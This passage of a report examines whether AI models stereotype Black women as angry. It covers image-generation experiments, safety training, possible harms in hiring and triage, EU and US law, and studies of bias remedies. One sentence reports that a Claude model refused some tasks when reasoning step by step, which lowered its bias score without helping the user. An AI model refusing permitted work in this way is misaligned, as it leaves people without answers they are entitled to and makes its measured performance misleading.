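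The data give this interpretation little support. The share of Black people grew much more in the happy pictures, from 8.18 to 19.73 percent, and the share of women grew for every emotion in the close-ups. In the everyday scenes, skin tone did not change significantly for anger. The paper also never combines race with gender, so we can't tell how many of the 63 angry Black people are women.

Even a count of angry Black women would need careful interpretation. If race and gender were unrelated in these pictures, the count would have risen from about 14 to about 53, mostly because of the image generator's general tendency to draw women.

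The descriptions rarely mentioned race and mostly called the subject "person" or "they", so the generator had to generate most of the new person's appearance without guidance from the text. The race of the person in the new picture matched that of the person in the angry photograph barely more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.04). The experiment mainly shows whom Stable Diffusion draws when a text describes an angry face without giving a race, and it provides no evidence that the text attached anger to Black women.

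### Whether safety training has removed the anger

Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive output, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Shieh and colleagues write that this training has made open bias less visible in the models' output, so researchers now look for subtler kinds. That would fit *Marked Personas*, where the models used "athletic" but not "violent".

The explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it. A proper test would give the same prompts to a model before and after its safety training. If the training removed a stereotype, only the earlier version should portray Black women as angrier than other people. *Marked Personas* and the study of half a million stories both used only finished models.

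There are also simpler explanations for the missing anger. People seldom describe themselves as angry, and a 100-word story about a mentor usually ends in gratitude. Chatbots also tend to write cheerfully about everyone. If anger is almost absent for all groups, any difference between them is very hard to detect. At a rate of 1 percent, 90 descriptions would include about one angry woman. A researcher would need about 4,700 texts per group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent.

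Newer studies of free text haven't closed this gap. In *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and a small Gemma model questions about leadership, careers and working life. The models answered either with no assigned identity or as one of six characters, including a Black woman with a disability in corporate America. They gave five answers to each question, and the researchers scored how much an assigned identity changed the stereotyped associations in the answers.

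The character's identity changed the scores, most in GPT-4o and hardly at all in Llama 4. But the scores measure associations between groups and stereotyped attributes rather than emotions, and little in the questions would make the character angry. The other five characters include no White woman with a disability and no Black man in the same job, so any change in the Black woman's scores could come from her race, gender, disability or workplace.

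The associations may persist in models' ratings even when they no longer show in overt wording. When AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki had recent models rate their reactions to news headlines, Black personas still reacted more negatively than White ones. A model might therefore write calm, admiring prose about a Black woman and still rate her reactions as more negative. Nobody seems to have tested both in the same model.

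The scenario from the filmed-outburst experiment by Motro and colleagues would suit a direct test. Readers who don't know the employee's race or gender could record whether the employee in each story gets angry, and whether the story presents the criticism or the employee's temper as the problem. The second question matters even if safety training has made angry outbursts rare, because a story can describe a woman as "difficult" without showing her angry.

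## Harms, legal limits and attempts to reduce the bias

A wrong anger label harms someone only if a person or a program acts on it. Törnberg's experiments, the study of Los Angeles tweets and similar audits document errors in the software's output, but none of them traces a label to a decision about a real person. The harms to Black women described below therefore remain possibilities.

### From a label to a decision

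GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked anger in about 7 percent of tweets with little African American dialect and 20 percent of tweets with more of it. Suppose an employer used software with these error rates to report anyone with at least three messages marked as angry out of 20. If the errors were independent, an employee who wrote 20 calm messages with little dialect would have a 16 percent chance of being reported. For an employee who used more dialect, the chance would be 79 percent, about five times as high, although the error rate per message is only about three times as high. The real gap could be smaller, since people probably use less dialect at work than on Twitter.

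A manager would then have to interpret the report and, if they saw only the label, might blame a Black woman's character, as viewers of the filmed outburst did.

Job applicants could face the same problem. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them for interviews. Such software might give an answer a lower score because of its tone without producing a separate anger label, which would make the error harder to find.

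In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection rules by using AI to detect the emotions of employees and customers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The case was about privacy and speech, not race or written text.

In mental-health triage, the main danger is that software labels another emotion as anger. A service might send messages that sound sad or frightened to a counsellor first. Using invented scenarios rather than patients' messages, Okawa and colleagues found that Llama more often mislabelled sadness as anger when answering as a Black person. If triage software made this mistake with Black women's messages, a depressed woman could wait longer for help. The risk is greater if the software allows only one emotion per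 message. The software might also find no distress at all in messages from a woman who keeps her feelings in check.

Content moderation usually targets abuse rather than anger, but models seem to connect the two. In Törnberg's experiment, they judged the dialect versions of messages both angrier and more toxic. A platform that relied on such judgments might hide a post or suspend its writer. The documented evidence comes from an earlier stage, when people label tweets for research. They marked tweets in African American dialect offensive far more often, including tweets that seemed to be by Black women. Those studies didn't examine whether any platform removed the women's posts.

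A correct anger label can also do harm. If a Black woman writes angrily about real discrimination, a system that hides angry posts also hides her complaint. Harris-Perry fears that human listeners will disregard such complaints too.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or gait. The Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" includes the same limit, but the article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data.

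The ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, because text is not biometric data. The Commission's example is software that infers emotions from text to determine the tone of an article, and the same reasoning should apply to a staff email or a job application. Typing rhythm does count as biometric data, so the ban stops an employer from inferring anger from how a woman types.

The Commission justifies this limit by its consistency with the rest of the Act, not by evidence that text analysis is more reliable. The Act's objections to emotion recognition are that people express emotions differently across cultures, and the software is unreliable and can discriminate. The errors on African American dialect suggest that these objections apply to text too. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still read the ban more broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum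 considers it unclear whether the ban covers software with another main purpose, such as a meeting transcriber that can also infer emotions.

Text software that escapes the ban may still count as "high-risk". The Act allows such systems but sets requirements for accuracy, risk management and human oversight. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission includes software that evaluates job applicants or monitors workers' behaviour, such as how they interact with colleagues. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of this category. For the uses discussed here, the rules are roughly these:

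| Use | Emotion inferred from voice or face | Emotion inferred from text |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants and staff | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | High-risk if it evaluates applicants or monitors staff |
| Students | Banned, with the same exceptions | High-risk for some purposes, such as admissions |
| Emergency patient triage | High-risk | High-risk |
| Content moderation | High-risk | Not on the high-risk list |

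The triage entry concerns emergency care, so it may not cover a counselling service's ordinary waiting list.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help auditors, who can't calculate an error rate for Black women without knowing the writers' race and gender.

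### Race and sex together in American law

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination. It could therefore apply to screening job applicants and staff, but not to a platform moderating its users or a clinic triaging its patients.

In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), the court refused to let plaintiffs combine race and sex claims, but *Race and Sex in Antidiscrimination Law* explains that they could still argue them as alternatives. The Women's History Network quotes the court's fear that combined claims would create many new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

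Considering race and sex discrimination claims separately can understate a disparity affecting Black women. In a hypothetical pool of 400 White men, 400 White women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women, screening software passes 40 percent of Black women and 60 percent of everyone else, a 20-point gap. A sex claim would show only a 4-point gap, because 56 percent of all women pass, compared with 60 percent of men. A race claim would show a 10-point gap, because 50 percent of all Black applicants pass, compared with 60 percent of White applicants.

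Some appeals courts later rejected this approach. In *Jefferies v Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit accepted that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or White women. The Tenth Circuit drew on *Jefferies* in 1987. In *Lam v University of Hawaii* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that discrimination against Asian women isn't just discrimination against women plus discrimination against Asian people. According to *Lam's Legacy*, commentators often call *Lam* the "high water mark" of intersectional claims under Title VII.

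Many courts now accept that Black women can face a distinct kind of discrimination, but they still lack an agreed method for judging such claims. *Title VII's Failures* argues that the law, as courts interpret it, gives no remedy for intersectional harm. The appeals decisions show that courts will hear some of these claims, so the argument is too strong on that point, but it may be closer to the truth about which claims succeed.

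The strength of an intersectional discrimination claim depends largely on whom the plaintiff can be compared with. Beck (2022), in *We Do Not Live Single Issue Lives*, discusses the comedian Mo'Nique's lawsuit over the pay Netflix offered her. Her case is much stronger if she can compare herself with every comedian who isn't a Black woman. If a court treated race and sex as separate claims, Netflix could answer the first by pointing to Dave Chappelle's pay and the second by pointing to Amy Schumer's. Beck also suggests that *Bostock v Clayton County* (2020) may affect such cases. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court reasoned that sex need only be one cause of an employer's decision, which leaves room for race to be another.

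A woman rejected because of an anger label would first have to find out that the label existed.

### Why separate remedies can miss the combination

Correcting race and gender separately can hide the same problem as suing over them separately. Suppose software wrongly marks 30 percent of Black women's calm messages as angry, and 10 percent of everyone else's. With equal numbers in each group, the average race gap and the average gender gap are both 10 points. A developer removes them by lowering the rate by 10 points for all Black writers and by 10 points for all women:

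| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 10% | 10% |
| White women | 10% | 0% |
| Black men | 10% | 0% |
| Black women | 30% | 10% |

The average error rate is now 5 percent for Black people, White people, women and men, so the software would pass separate audits of race and gender. But its error rate for Black women is still 10 points higher than for White women or Black men. Lowering the rate equally for all Black writers changes the race gap by the same amount among women as among men, so the interaction stays at 20 points.

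Training a model to ignore gender might also make it less sensitive to race, or bias tied to the combination of race and gender might survive corrections for both. To test this, a researcher could train one copy of a model on matched sentences that vary only race, another on sentences that vary only gender, and a third on sentences covering all four groups, then compare the remaining interactions between race and gender. Two recent studies of remedies don't settle the question, because one left out race and the other left out gender.

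### Prompts, training and critics

Herbert and colleagues tried four ways to reduce gender bias in Mistral-7B, a small open model, when it chose emotions for people described in captions. Three changed only the prompt, which told the model to disregard any gender bias, showed it a man and a woman with identical emotions, or asked it to explain its reasoning. In the fourth, they trained the model further on 100 captions, each in a male and a female version with the same correct emotions.

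| Remedy | Emotions with a significant gender gap, out of 26 | Extra emotion labels for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.0% |
| Instruction to disregard bias | 1 | 2.3% |
| Worked examples | 5 | 1.9% |
| Explained reasoning | 1 | 2.6% |
| Further training | 0 | 0.5% |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that training works and prompting doesn't, but the untreated model had little measurable bias to remove, since 26 tests at the 0.05 level would produce about one significant result by chance. The near-equal number of labels after training is somewhat better evidence that training works. Anger never differed significantly by gender, with or without a remedy, so the study provides no evidence on how to remove a bias in anger. The researchers also didn't check whether the trained model's answers were accurate, so a model that gave everyone the same wrong answer would have passed their test.

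Training can also create differences in the emotions a model assigns. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then gave both copies the same 1,000 captions with gender removed. The copy trained on women assigned suffering 79 times and fear 23 times, while the copy trained on men assigned suffering 20 times and fear 59 times. The two copies assigned anger about equally often (20 and 17 times). The two sets of training captions also described different scenes, which could explain some of the gap.

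Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, tested remedies for dialect bias. They gave three models 15 sentences in both standard English and African American dialect, and asked for adjectives, jobs, names and judgments of trust. Another language model scored how biased each answer was, from 1 to 10. The remedies were an instruction to be unbiased, step-by-step reasoning about bias, and a "multi-agent" process in which one model answers, another criticises the answer and a third revises it. The table shows how much higher the bias score was for the dialect versions:

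| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Critic and reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The multi-agent process gave the smallest gap in every model. Step-by-step reasoning appeared to widen the gap in Llama. Without a remedy, Llama's answers entrusted an important task to the writers of 11 of the 15 standard sentences and 7 of the dialect ones. With step-by-step reasoning, the numbers were 14 and 2.

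Each average covers about 120 answers, and the scores vary widely. Assuming the answers are independent, Claude's drop from 2.03 to 0.38 is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The difference between 0.67 and 0.38 is well under one standard error, so the critic may be no better for Claude than a single sentence of instruction, which takes much less computation. Claude also refused some tasks when it reasoned step by step, which can lower a bias score without helping someone who needs an answer.

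The sentence pairs are also uneven. One standard version contains "ain't", while one dialect version has "tired as hell" in place of "exhausted". None of the tasks was about emotion. Most of the names the models suggested for the dialect writers were men's, such as Marcus and Jamal, so the remedies may have worked mainly on stereotypes of Black men.

### Whether answers should be the same for every group

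Training a model to attribute the same emotions to men and women assumes that equal answers are correct. Herbert and colleagues use equal answers as a neutral point for measuring bias and say this isn't a claim about how people feel. They concede that different answers could be justified if women and men express emotions differently, and that they have no data to decide this.

The argument for predicting different emotions for different people is that the same event can mean different things to them. A Black woman who loses a promotion without explanation may have seen employers pass over other Black women, and so have more reason to suspect unfairness. If anger is a response to perceived injustice, she may have more reason to be angry than a White man in the same position. Using a model that always predicts his reaction for her would make his experience the standard.

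The argument for identical answers is that a group's average reveals little about one person. Even if Black women felt more anger after such events on average, a particular woman might not, and a prompt that gives only her race and gender contains no evidence about her. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to American employment law in *Los Angeles v Manhart* (1978), when it ruled that an employer couldn't make women pay more into a pension fund even though women live longer on average.

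Anyone who defends a model's answers by appealing to real differences also needs evidence that those differences exist and match the answers. A model that followed Walley-Jean's study of young African American women would attribute less anger to Black women. Discrimination can't easily justify attributing more anger to Black women for every kind of event. A researcher could test this by comparing events that might involve discrimination, such as a lost promotion, with events that probably don't, such as lost keys. If a model attributes extra anger to Black women in both cases, a stereotype is the more likely explanation.

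Whether a model should consider race and gender also depends on the task. A model that predicts how a stranger would feel has little information to use, so the person's likely experience of discrimination may be relevant. A classifier that labels the emotion in a message has the writer's own words, so assumptions about how angry Black women are should not change how it labels a calm message. It should still account for dialect, because it has to interpret African American Vernacular English correctly to give two sentences with the same meaning the same label.
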